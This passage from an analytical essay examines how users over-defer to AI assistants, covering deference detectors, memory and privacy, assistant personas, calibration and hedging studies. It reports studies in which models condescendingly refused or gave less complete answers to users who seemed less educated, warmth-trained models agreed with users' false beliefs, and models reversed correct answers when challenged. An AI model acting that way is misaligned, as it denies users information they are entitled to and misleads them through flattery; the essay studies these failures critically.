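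A chat transcript contains little of this, and it can also mislead. Some heavily reliant participants hesitated over an answer and asked a follow-up question, then accepted the error anyway. In a transcript, the follow-up question would look like checking, as would Winters's repeated questions about whether ChatGPT was sure he didn't need a doctor.

Extreme deference leaves clearer traces, but it is so rare that even a very good detector would mostly raise false alarms. An AI model rated about one Claude.ai conversation in 3,900 as showing severe authority projection, or about 256 in a million. A detector that catches 95% of severe cases (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 99% of other conversations (its specificity) would flag about 244 of those 256. It would also flag about 9,997 conversations that aren't severe, so only about 2% of its alarms would be right.

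For half of the alarms to be right, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one ordinary conversation in 4,100. Real detectors may be much worse than this imaginary one. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating people's trust from how their work with the AI had gone, such as how often it had recently been right. None scored above 0.5 at picking out moments of high or low trust. A perfect detector would score 1, and one that missed half of these moments and was wrong in half of its alarms would score 0.5. The researchers didn't analyze anything people wrote, so a model that reads a long conversation might do better.

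Milder deference is more common, which changes the result. The table applies the same imaginary detector to a million conversations. The last row uses KFF's finding that 42% of adults who used AI for physical health advice didn't follow up with a doctor or other provider.

| What the detector looks for | How common it is | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
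| Severe authority projection | 1 in 3,900 | 244 | 9,997 | 2% |
| Authority projection at any level | 1 in 164 | 5,784 | 9,939 | 37% |
| Acting without following up | 42 in 100 | 399,000 | 5,800 | 99% |

The alarms are more reliable further down the table, but there is also less reason to have them. Most of the conversations in the second row contain nothing more worrying than "you're the expert on this". The group in the last row is so large that a provider might as well give everyone the extra care, and no detector could identify the group's members from their messages.

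### What to do when an alarm is probably wrong

If 98% of alarms are false, the response to an alarm has to do little harm to people who didn't need it. Suppose, as in earlier invented examples, that checking an answer costs the provider $5 and that an answer is worth $375 to a wrongly flagged user. Checking the answer after each of the 10,241 alarms would cost about $51,000, or $210 for each severe case caught. Refusing to answer after each alarm would cost the wrongly flagged users about $3.7 million, or more than $15,000 for each severe case caught.

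An alarm could therefore justify checking the answer again, asking what other medicines the user takes, or giving the main reason why the answer might be wrong. Someone who triggered the alarm by writing a story about a master and a servant would hardly mind these steps. But an alarm alone wouldn't be enough to justify refusing to answer, lecturing users about relying too much on AI, or contacting someone else. A message saying that the user is about to take a dangerous dose would justify a much firmer response because of the danger, even if the user had never deferred to anyone.

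These mild responses may do too little for a person who writes "I submit to your wisdom completely". But some of them help the assistant judge whether a user is deferring too much. If the assistant asks what the user thinks and the user replies with an argument, the concern was probably mistaken. A reply like "whatever you say" gives the assistant more reason to encourage the user to talk to someone else.

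### Memory and privacy

Memory across conversations could also make alarms more reliable. Suppose one user in 3,900 consistently treats the assistant as a supreme authority, and the detector raises an alarm only after flagging two of a user's conversations. If its mistakes were independent, it would catch about 231 of the 256 such users in a million and wrongly flag about 100 others, so 70% of its alarms would be right. The real figure would be lower because the mistakes wouldn't be independent, since someone wrongly flagged for role-play will probably role-play again.

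Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on single exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. It suggests that studying users could help, but Sharma and colleagues could not do this because of privacy restrictions.

The privacy objection is serious because a record of how readily someone defers would be useful to anyone who wanted to sell them something. Srinivasan and Thomason warn that a system could use its estimates of people's trust to manipulate them, and they encourage developers to tell users when an assistant is making such estimates. A provider could also let users see and delete the record, and keep it from the people who design advertising and subscriptions. But users would have to trust that the provider had done all this, and the safeguards are meant to protect people who already trust the provider too much.

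### Worse answers for people who seem to know less

Without a record of past conversations, a provider might use traits such as education, age, illness or first language to guess which users defer. Such traits are poor evidence of deference, as in the case of the bereaved cardiologist who corrects the assistant's dose. Several studies also suggest that language models tend to give worse answers when a user seems to know less.

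In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 (models from 2023 and 2024) multiple-choice questions preceded by short biographies of imaginary users. On questions about common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English. Claude refused to answer almost 11% of questions from foreign users with little education, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The researchers judged about 44% of its refusals to less educated users to be condescending or mocking.

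In one reply, Claude declined to answer because the question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village", and added that it didn't want to mislead the user. Tailoring responses to individual users can go wrong in this way. The refusal denied the user information that better educated users received, even though it resembled caution on behalf of someone who couldn't check the answer.

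The biographies were exaggerated, and few people introduce themselves to a chatbot this way. But Poole-Dayan and colleagues worry that memory features could supply the same details without the user mentioning them. Newer tests have used more natural cues and found smaller gaps. *MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on thousands of English and Chinese wordings of 60 low-risk medical questions. Some wordings used accurate medical terms, while others used the vaguer language of someone who knows little about medicine.

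The models almost never refused or added excessive disclaimers, and medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers. But all five models left out more information, including explanations, warning signs and next steps, when the question sounded less informed. The average difference was only 0.117 points on a five-point scale. Casual wording made almost no difference to this score, so the models seem to have responded to signs of limited knowledge rather than informality. Xu, Yang and colleagues did not test whether the less complete answers led anyone to a worse decision.

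Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, found a similar pattern in writing tasks. They gave 34 open-weight models (ones anyone can download) English requests of varying fluency, which an AI system had translated from Chinese. A one-point improvement in an aspect of fluency, on a four-point scale, raised response quality by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five, compared with about 0.21 for making a model ten times larger. One aspect was how fully the request developed its ideas, so some of the gap may come from people asking for less rather than getting less for the same request. According to *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026), models also gave consistently worse answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew than in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese.

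None of these studies measured deference. But people who know little about a subject are often the least able to notice what an answer omits, so giving them less complete answers reverses the principle in *Montgomery*, where the court thought patients who knew least about a risk most needed to hear about it. Xu, Yang and colleagues also told the models to keep the medical content the same for everyone and adapt only the wording. Omissions fell in four of the five models, by about 8% for Claude, but rose slightly in DeepSeek's model.

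That instruction sets a single standard and fits it to the individual. It also suggests an answer to Ben-Shahar's question of whether personalized rules would destroy equality under the law. Different treatment is easier to defend when nobody gets less information because of it. B has a complaint if the assistant leaves out the risk of bleeding because B seems uneducated, but not if it explains the same risk in plainer words.

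### Is extra care paternalistic?

Epistemic paternalism is interfering with people's inquiries, without their consent, to improve their beliefs or understanding. Alvin Goldman, who introduced the idea in a 1991 paper, thought it could be right to protect jurors from their own biases, for instance by withholding evidence likely to mislead them. Ahlstrom-Vij, in *Epistemic Paternalism*, defends such interference as a general policy because he thinks we can't rely on ourselves to improve our thinking. B's case seems to support him, since B saw no reason to check the answer and so would not have asked for protection.

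Many of the precautions discussed here don't meet the definition of paternalism. Checking an answer against a database interferes with nobody, and every answer requires selecting some facts and leaving out others. A user who reads a reason for doubt can ignore it. Compulsory pauses and withheld verdicts do interfere, but users who want them could consent by choosing them in the settings. However, the most deferential users may be the least likely to do so. A provider could turn the pauses on by default for risky questions and let anyone turn them off. This would still be mildly paternalistic, but it would leave the final decision to the user.

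T. M. Scanlon had earlier questioned this kind of protection because it threatens people's autonomy. Goldman accepted that its legitimacy depends on who has control, how much they control and what rights people have. Croce, in *Epistemic Paternalism and Epistemic Authority*, notes that philosophers have paid little attention to who is entitled to interfere. A judge who excludes evidence follows public rules, and a higher court can overrule her. An AI company that decides what millions of people are ready to hear faces no comparable check, and it may have a financial interest in the result. These concerns seem to count more against secretly tailoring answers to each user than against a published standard, which outsiders can read and criticize.

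A single standard can still be paternalistic, and if it is, it interferes with more people than adjusting care to each user would. Individual adjustment leaves most users alone but implies that the provider doubts the judgment of the rest. With the hypothetical detector, that doubt would be unfounded in 98% of cases.

### Why a provider might prefer not to know

In *Paris v Stepney Borough Council*, the council owed Edward Paris extra precautions because it knew he was blind in one eye. If a detector had flagged Winters's conversations in the spring of 2025, his lawyers could have argued that OpenAI knew he was relying on ChatGPT for medical advice and did nothing. A company without a detector could reply that it had no way of knowing. If courts judged providers only by what they knew about each user's deference, providers could most easily limit their duty by not finding out.

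False alarms add to the provider's legal risk, because each one also leaves a record that a lawyer could cite later. Providers also have a commercial reason not to investigate deference. Users give above-average ratings to conversations with more disempowerment potential, so a provider that investigates may find a problem with something its customers like.

Knowing more wouldn't always lead a provider to take better care of people. Srinivasan and Thomason observe that a company that makes an assistant for doctors may worry more about doctors trusting it too much than too little, because misplaced trust could leave the company liable. Such a company might have the assistant refuse to answer at every alarm, although checking the answer would be much better for users.

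The law already has a partial remedy for a provider's incentive not to notice deference. In *Montgomery*, the doctor's duty covered risks she ought to have known would matter to her patient, and Lange's fiduciary duty of care includes a duty to investigate. A provider could meet a similar requirement by measuring how often users overall act on wrong answers, without monitoring individuals. A single standard for the content of answers removes more of the incentive, because the provider would owe B the same database check whether or not it had noticed B's deference.

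Legislators could also encourage providers to look for problems by promising that a company's own research wouldn't count against it in court if it published the results and acted on them. Injured users would then lose some of their best evidence. Without such a promise, though, the public depends on companies to volunteer what they find. Anthropic published its figures on authority projection, but a company that publishes voluntarily can stop when the results become embarrassing.

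## How an assistant's persona invites deference

The retired pharmacist who put up a notice owed her neighbors more than one who only saw a neighbor copying her. An assistant has no notice, but it has a persona, meaning the character, tone and role it presents to users. Parts of a persona may lead people to defer without inviting them to, just as a deep voice can make a speaker more persuasive even if he has promised nothing.

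A cue plausibly counts as an invitation to defer if a sensible user would take it as a reason to rely on the answer, and if the provider chose it or kept it after learning of its effect. A deep voice fails this test because it has nothing to do with accuracy. A rumor that the assistant never makes mistakes also fails, unless the provider spreads it.

### Credentials and confidence

An assistant invites deference most clearly by claiming to be qualified. If it introduced itself as a pharmacist, B would have much the same reason to believe it as to believe a stranger behind a pharmacy counter. Few general-purpose assistants claim a license, but they can draw on other people's authority by citing sources. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Yifan Ding and others in which citations made people trust a chatbot's answers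 more, even when the citations were random. It also cites research showing that fewer than 1% of people who see a Google AI summary click through to verify it. Some may check elsewhere, but citations probably reassure many people who never open them. A provider that displays citations should therefore make sure they support the answer.

A confident tone invites deference less directly. Lack and colleagues point out that people normally expect speakers to assert only what they have evidence for, so a flat "yes, that's safe" implies that evidence exists. Research on witnesses suggests that listeners rely on how confident a witness sounds, even when the testimony contains contradictions.

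Users can learn something from an assistant's confidence. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* cites a 2025 finding that more capable models express more confidence. But it cites another from the same year that models are too confident in their first answers and then overreact when someone contradicts them. By the test above, a confident tone invites deference, since providers shape it in training and B had no other evidence that the answer was right. The invitation is misleading if the assistant sounds equally sure when it is wrong.

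### Human-like speech and warmth

An assistant that says "I understand" or "let me think" encourages people to see it as having a mind. Lack and colleagues call this perception a "vehicle, not a driver" of deference. It makes it possible to hand a judgment over to the assistant, while a belief that the assistant knows more than we do gives us a reason to. We wouldn't ask most people to calculate a drug dose, for example, even though they have minds. On this account, human-like speech alone does little to encourage deference.

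An assistant's persona may affect how far people extend their trust in it. Someone who can diagnose pneumonia from a chest scan usually has broader medical knowledge, so people who think of a model as a doctor may expect the same of it. Lack and colleagues call this the fallacy of composition, and warn that a model that can make this diagnosis might fail on rarer diseases. They offer no experiment showing that human-like speech causes the mistake. Expecting broad ability is also less of a mistake with current general-purpose assistants, which have it, than with a system built only to read scans.

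A warm tone seems to show the good will that Baier thinks we rely on when we trust someone, but it doesn't show competence, as Hawley's "terribly nice" but ignorant adviser illustrates. Even so, warmth would be harmless if it didn't change the answers.

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) describes an experiment that trained five language models on warmer versions of existing answers. The rewritten answers were meant to reassure users, validate their feelings and sound like a trusted friend, while preserving every factual detail. The warmer models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the original models on tasks such as answering medical questions. They were also more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad. Since the rewriting was supposed to leave the facts unchanged, the models probably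 learned to avoid contradicting people along with the friendly tone.

In the earlier invented example, where acting on a wrong answer costs $10,000, B, who defers, would lose more than A, who checks, if warmth raised the error rate from 5% to 15%. The value of an answer would fall from $375 to $125 for A, and from $502.50 to a loss of $392.50 for B. Providers can presumably reduce this effect by training for accuracy and warmth together, and they have good reasons to keep some warmth, since a bereaved user deserves kindness. But they can't judge the balance from user approval, because users tend to approve of risky conversations too.

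### Memory of the user

Memory can make an assistant a better authority for a particular person. Suppose C mentioned warfarin in March and asked about ibuprofen in June. An assistant that remembered the first conversation could catch a danger that C had missed.

However, an assistant with a partial memory may seem to know more than it does. If it asks how C's back has been since the move, C may assume that it also remembers the warfarin, and not mention it again. If the system stored the backache but not the prescription, C would be worse off than with an assistant that obviously remembered nothing.

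*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers the now detailed instructions on using stored information in OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. The model should adapt to what it knows about the user without overgeneralizing, and should work the information in "silently or naturally" when possible. This makes the conversation pleasant, but C can't tell which facts the assistant has taken into account. For medical questions, it would be safer for the assistant to name them, as in "I'm assuming you take no other medicines".

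An assistant that remembers people invites them to believe that its answers fit their circumstances. Winters alleges something like this, but he blames several features of ChatGPT at once, so his case can't show how much memory contributed.

### Displayed reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps before giving a final answer, a technique called chain of thought. The steps can improve accuracy by letting the model do more computation. Users often see only a summary, which a smaller model may have written, or a label such as "planning".

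Lack and colleagues argue that displaying its reasoning steps makes an assistant seem a mind worth deferring to. A model that writes that it first assumed one thing, then reconsidered the evidence and changed its view, sounds like a careful person. Users also tend to assume that machines are precise and objective. Together, these impressions suggest an adviser that understands as a person does but lacks human failings. But the displayed steps may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so users may be trusting reasons that had little to do with the answer.

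Lack and colleagues make this argument without testing whether displayed reasoning makes people defer, and they don't claim that it always does. The closest experimental evidence is mixed. In Xu and colleagues' skin study, written explanations did more harm than a prediction alone when the AI was wrong, but participants saw a finished explanation, not a model working through a problem. Landes and colleagues found that moral advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with no reasons.

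Lack and colleagues want to discourage asking models to give users reasons for their answers. They would prefer to justify reliance with studies of outcomes, just as doctors can prescribe a drug without knowing exactly how it works if good trials show that it does. Even a faithful account of a model's reasoning wouldn't justify relying on its answer, because that reasoning can lead to a wrong answer.

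This is persuasive for B, who can't evaluate an argument about pharmacology and would learn more from a measured error rate, but less so for the other users. A could show the steps to the pharmacist, and C might notice a step that read "assuming no blood thinners" and remember the leaflet. Removing the reasoning would protect people who find it impressive but deprive those who can use it. A short list of assumptions might help C without the appearance of deep thought.

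### When a user objects

A persona also shows in how an assistant responds to doubt. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, from September 2026, compares how 14 models reacted when a simulated user challenged their answers. The researchers wrote 210 questions on health, law, finance, politics, religion, science and history, split equally among requests for facts, explanations and advice. Each model answered each question once, and the researchers then challenged that same answer in six ways, each in mild, medium and strong versions.

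| Challenge | What the user disputes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual correction | Whether the answer is true | "That's completely false." |
| Evidence or source | The grounds for it | "That's baseless." |
| Competence | The model's knowledge or ability | "Your reasoning is flawed." |
| Established knowledge | Whether it fits accepted views | "That contradicts standard interpretations." |
| Role | The model's right to advise | "You're not qualified to advise on this." |
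| Accountability | Whether the advice is responsible | "That advice could cause real harm." |

Not every challenge suits every question, so there were 2,310 scenarios and 32,340 replies. An AI judge rated each reply on whether the model kept its claim, whom it treated as the authority, how it handled the disagreement socially, and what support it offered.

The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies and validated the user in 85%, for instance by agreeing that the user had a point. They openly resisted in 2.3%. About a third of replies contained an apology, and 59% of those still kept the claim, which is roughly one in five of all replies.

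Standing by the claim was often right, since about 96% of the models' initial answers to factual questions were correct and the simulated users objected whatever the answer was. The apology is more worrying, because a user could take it as a sign that the model had reconsidered. The researchers suggest this danger but didn't test how people interpret the replies.

In health advice, 57% of the replies deferred to an outside authority, often by recommending a doctor, compared with 5.7% for factual questions across all subjects. B's question could be either kind, depending on its wording. "Is ibuprofen safe with warfarin?" is a factual question, while "Should I take ibuprofen?" is a request for advice. A doubtful user might get a referral for only one of these wordings, and B, who never objected, might not have got one for either.

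The models differed widely in how often they abandoned their claim, from 0.8% of replies for GPT-5.2 to 40% for a small DeepSeek model. Claude Haiku 4.5 yielded to the user 26 percentage points more often than average. Grok 4.1 named specific evidence 50 points more often than average, and Mistral 7B relied on bare assertion 47 points more often. When the simulated user called them unqualified, most models became less likely to keep their claim, by as much as 26 points for Qwen 2.5 72B, but Claude Opus 4.6 became slightly more likely to. Being called unqualified is a reason to recommend a pharmacist, but it isn't new evidence about ibuprofen.

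More capable models didn't behave alike, and the researchers attribute the differences to choices in training, so a provider can't easily excuse its assistant's reaction to doubt as an unavoidable feature of the technology. But the study has limits. Each exchange ended after one challenge, newer models have since replaced several of those tested, and the judge, Llama 3.3 70B, was also one of the 14 models. The judge agreed with a human rater about what happened to the claim in 71% of a sample, though many of the disagreements were about how much a claim had changed.

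People like Winters, who ask the assistant whether it is sure, have the most to gain from assistants handling that question better. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* cites a 2024 experiment in which models of that time reversed their answers about 46% of the time after a simple "are you sure?", and became less accurate on average. If an assistant changes its mind that easily, its reply is nearly worthless as a check, whether it says yes or no.

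### What providers' rules say

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) called the assistant "fundamentally a tool" and aimed to "maximize users' autonomy". The revision of October 29, 2026 has five central values, including facilitating human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. An assistant could respect B's autonomy by answering the question and leaving B alone, but it might have to teach B something to strengthen B's ability to choose.

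The new Spec also limits how far the model may go. Mowshowitz quotes a warning that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can suggest that they might regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have made.

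In their January 2026 constitution, Askell and colleagues ask Claude to encourage independent thinking rather than reliance on itself. But they accept reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, as when someone wants working code but doesn't want to learn programming. Both companies therefore appeal to what users would think on reflection. B would probably endorse asking an accurate assistant about ibuprofen, but not one that often got such questions wrong. To apply this test, a company has to know how reliable its assistant is, and B has to be told.

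The companies differ more over character. Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and says the constitution puts more emphasis on character and virtue. OpenAI removed earlier instructions to "love humanity" and "be curious" when it cut its guidance on style, but Mowshowitz objects that these were never just matters of style. Askell and colleagues, by contrast, describe Claude in human terms because they expect its reasoning to draw on human concepts and think that encouraging some human-like qualities "may be actively desirable".

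Critics think this persona poses a risk to users. The Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* objects that Anthropic presents Claude as a seasoned colleague when its outputs come from statistical prediction. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that the constitution encourages readers to credit the model with a human being's moral character. The first objection is incomplete because knowing how a system produces its answers isn't enough to judge how good they are. As for the second, Anthropic wrote the constitution mainly for Claude, so few users will read it. The constitution invites deference only to the extent that the character it describes comes through in conversation. Anthropic can foresee that effect, even if it chose the character for other reasons.

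Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* reports that OpenAI separately trained a version of GPT-5 to discourage exclusive attachment to ChatGPT, using clinicians' descriptions of unhealthy attachment. This training may help lonely users, but B deferred to the assistant without being attached to it.

Newsroom America's summary also says that, under the new Spec, acting with care includes "doing work people can rely on". OpenAI replied to Winters that nobody should use ChatGPT in place of medical care. The Spec's aim of reliable work doesn't guarantee any particular answer, and it came long after Winters fell ill. But a company that publicly aims to do reliable work will find it harder to argue that it didn't invite users to rely on it.

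### Expert, peer or mentor

A provider could give its assistant the persona of an expert who delivers verdicts, a peer who offers opinions, or a mentor who tries to make users less dependent. OpenAI has tried something like a peer, according to TechRadar's *View your relationship to the user as one of equals*. The title quotes the persona's instructions, which also include "feel no obligation to be subservient".

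Suppose each design works perfectly. The expert makes both users defer as B does, and the peer makes both check answers as A does. The mentor teaches both to reject wrong answers as often as A does and accept right ones as often as B does. The table shows what an answer would then be worth to either user, using the same invented figures as before.

| Design | Assistant wrong 5% of the time | Assistant wrong 10% of the time |
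|---|---|---|
| Expert | $502.50 | $55 |
| Peer | $375 | $250 |
| Mentor | $802.50 | $655 |

An expert persona is better than a peer persona when the assistant is accurate, and much worse when it isn't. It affects A more than B, because B was already deferring, while A might now stop asking the pharmacist. If inviting trust creates a stronger obligation, as one view holds, the provider would then owe A more care as well.

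A peer persona leaves users freer to disagree, but it is strange to call an assistant an "equal" when it knows far more pharmacology than B. People also take advice from friends without checking it. If the peer is warm, B may defer just as much while thinking of the advice as a second opinion.

The mentor comes out far ahead in the table only because the table assumes that teaching works and takes no time. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people followed most of the wrong advice even with financial incentives and immediate feedback. Instead of giving a full tutorial, a mentor could tell B to check the warfarin leaflet whenever a new painkiller comes up. That takes one sentence, and it would have exposed the assistant's mistake, because the leaflet doesn't depend on the assistant being right. A mentor that taught a false rule about ibuprofen would do more lasting harm than an expert that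 gave one wrong answer, since B would apply the rule again.

A mentor would be more useful to the daughter deciding about the care home than to B, who would benefit mainly when the lesson is short or the question is likely to come up again. No single persona suits both, so a provider might do better to adjust how much the assistant teaches to the question than to give it a teacher's personality.

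### The cost of seeming unimpressive

If an impressive persona invites too much deference, a provider might make its assistant deliberately plain, hesitant or a little clumsy. The objection is that this misleads users when the assistant is reliable. If it is wrong once in 1,000 times, then with the same invented figures, an answer is worth about $941 to someone who defers like B and $497.50 to someone who checks like A. If the persona led B to check like A, B would lose more than $440 a question.

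Pretending to be unsure so that users think for themselves would also be a kind of deception. A doctor who did this with a diagnosis would be giving her patients false evidence about it. Under OpenAI's new Spec, models should be truthful about what they know and what they don't.

But removing cues that exaggerate reliability is different from adding cues that understate it. A train timetable has no charm, credentials or memory of its readers, and people don't think it less reliable for that. An assistant could likewise drop the flattery and the show of deep thought, answer plainly, and tell users how often it gets questions of that kind right. This would not deceive users, although some would find the assistant less pleasant to use.

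An assistant usually keeps the same manner across subjects, even though it is more reliable in some than in others. A confident tone might suit its answers about drug interactions but exaggerate its ability to judge a pain in the calf. A more modest persona would correct that impression, but it would also make the answers about drug interactions seem less reliable than they are.

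## Hedging: when stated uncertainty protects a user who defers

Hedging, which means stating uncertainty or limits alongside an answer, can be more selective than a modest persona. An assistant can answer plainly about drug interactions and admit that it can't judge a pain in the calf. Whether this protects B depends on the hedge's content, whether it accompanies the answers that are wrong, and whether B acts on it.

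### Four kinds of hedge

The assistant could have added any of these to its wrong answer about ibuprofen and warfarin:

| Kind of hedge | Example | What B would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Blanket disclaimer | "AI can make mistakes." | Realize that this answer might be one of them |
| Confidence statement | "I'm not sure, but I think it's safe." | Treat the answer as a guess and look elsewhere |
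| Checkable reason for doubt | "Some painkillers increase bleeding. Your warfarin leaflet lists them." | Read the leaflet |
| Referral | "Ask a pharmacist before you take it." | Find a pharmacist |

B could skip all of them. The disclaimer is the easiest to skip because it is the same for every question and doesn't suggest any action. A confidence statement is harder to miss because it is part of the answer, but B still has to work out what to do about it. The leaflet is probably in B's bathroom cabinet, so reading it takes less effort than finding a pharmacist.

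The assistant can give a confidence statement or a reason for doubt only if it recognizes that a particular answer might be wrong. If it is sure of a wrong answer, it will give neither. A provider can attach a disclaimer or a referral to every answer about medicines, so those hedges are the most likely to accompany a confident mistake, but they reveal the least about it.

Disclaimers have become rare in models' answers. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or that its answer could not replace medical advice. Such statements appeared in 26.3% of answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only 2022 model, and 0.97% of answers from the 2025 models. Winters alleges a similar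 loss of disclaimers within his own conversations.

The researchers didn't count advice to see a doctor, so the models may still give it. They also bypassed the usual apps, which often display a permanent notice. The decline would have made little difference to B anyway, because even the 2022 model gave disclaimers in only 0.3% of its answers about medication safety and drug interactions.

### Calibration and knowing which answers to check

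Calibration is the match between how confident a source sounds and how often it is right. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions, calls every answer "very likely" right, and gets 70 right. A user who takes "very likely" to mean 90% will trust the answers too much. If the assistant said "70% likely" every time instead, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the user still couldn't tell from that which answers to check.

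Now suppose it sorts the same 100 answers into two groups:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 60 "confident" answers | 57 | 3 |
| 40 "doubtful" answers | 13 | 27 |

A user who has time to check 40 answers can now check the doubtful ones and find 27 of the 30 mistakes. Without the sorting, she would have to pick 40 at random and could expect to find 12.

Researchers use the term "discrimination" for this ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The invented assistant scores about 0.86. That is slightly better than real models, which usually score between 0.70 and 0.85 on factual questions, according to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*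 (2026).

At that level, withholding doubtful answers deprives users of many valid ones, which hedging lets them keep. The same paper gives an example in which a model could cut its error rate from 25% to 5% only by discarding more than half of its valid answers.

### From the model's confidence to the user's

A model's internal confidence may be a fair guide to which of its answers are doubtful, even when users can't tell. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate from a model's explanations how likely its answers were to be right. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, are now old. Their internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78 on the measure just described, while the participants' estimates scored about 0.6. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

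The researchers also tested explanations that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". When they analyzed only the cases where this wording matched the model's internal confidence, people judged more accurately whether the model's answers were correct, but their own choices on multiple-choice questions did not improve. When participants rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Participants had only their own knowledge to fall back on, so recognizing a doubtful answer did not help them much.

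Kim and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, report a September 2023 experiment in which 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could search the web. Most of them also saw AI answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, half of which were wrong. For one group, half of the AI's answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…". This group agreed with the AI less often than people who saw no hedges (74.8% vs. 80.9%) and got more of the questions right (72.8% vs. 63.9%).

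The hedges helped even though the researchers had placed them at random, unrelated to which answers were wrong. They seem to have worked as a general warning. When the AI was wrong, hedging raised people's accuracy from 33.0% to 47.8%. Participants without AI got 64.7% of those questions right, so the hedges closed nearly half of the gap. When the AI was right, accuracy did not fall. People in the hedged group reported searching the web for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. Impersonal hedges, such as "There is uncertainty, but…", had a smaller effect on accuracy that could have been due to chance.

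A general warning makes sense for an assistant that is wrong half the time. If it were wrong once in 1,000 times, nearly all of the extra searches prompted by the warning would be wasted.

### Does a hedge make people check?

Outside the laboratory, users check hedged answers only slightly more often than unhedged ones. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analyzed 489,283 exchanges from two collections of chatbot conversations. The odds that a user would ask for evidence or confirmation rather than carry on were about 10% higher after an answer that expressed uncertainty. The records don't show whether users checked elsewhere, and asking the same assistant "Are you sure?" counted as checking. Nearly 32% of answers mentioned research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% included a web address that users could check. The records may not have preserved every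 source.

More detail about uncertainty can discourage checking. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people AI answers to hard medical questions, with links and a search panel. A single uncertainty score for the whole answer did not significantly change how often people agreed with the AI. Shading each word by its uncertainty raised agreement from 67% to 73%. When each step of the argument had its own score, people clicked on links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% without scores. They may have treated the scores as a substitute for checking. None of the designs made people more accurate.

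A reason for doubt works better when the user can easily check it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when the AI listed its sources. So pointing B to a line in the leaflet is more likely to help than describing the pharmacology.

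Hedges can be very effective when they appear on the answers that are wrong. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) had 210 people judge whether an AI had placed the correct puzzle piece. Participants who saw only the AI's usual message, and not the board, accepted 78% of its wrong placements. When the message also described the piece precisely and the researchers added hedges to the wrong placements, people accepted 36% of the wrong placements and still accepted 74% of the correct ones.

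But the researchers knew which placements were wrong. When they used the model's own uncertainty to decide where to hedge, the hedges could do more harm than good, because in this task that uncertainty was barely better than chance at identifying errors. Models are better at identifying their errors on factual questions, so hedges about medicines may match actual errors more often than hedges about puzzle pieces.

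The wording also has to sound like doubt. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 invented chatbot replies about health problems, and they generally thought the chatbot sounded confident even when its wording was tentative. One tentative reply was "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration", which many people would take as reassurance. Blunter phrases have much larger effects. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% that began "I am certain it's".

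### Users who trust AI most

Warnings can lower trust among people who trust AI too much. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, compared that notice with cards that described particular risks and gave examples. Among 500 US adults, average trust in AI for health information was 3.13 out of 5 with the notice alone and 2.73 with the cards. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than general ones. The effect was larger among people who knew less about AI, who tended to trust it more in the first place.

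However, the cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on AI, and those who least enjoyed analytical thinking became less confident. The experiment measured attitudes, so it can't show whether anyone would have checked an answer. Someone who trusts all of an assistant's answers a little less still doesn't know which ones to doubt.

*Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption* (Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results from two experiments with 338 students and 563 online workers. Participants saw a hospital's discharge instructions next to an AI version, which in some cases contained three deliberate errors. People who said they depended more on AI trusted the AI version more, and their trust varied less with its accuracy. Putting key passages in bold did not help. These users noticed less even with the correct text in front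 of them, though the study tested bold type rather than hedges and measured dependence rather than deference.

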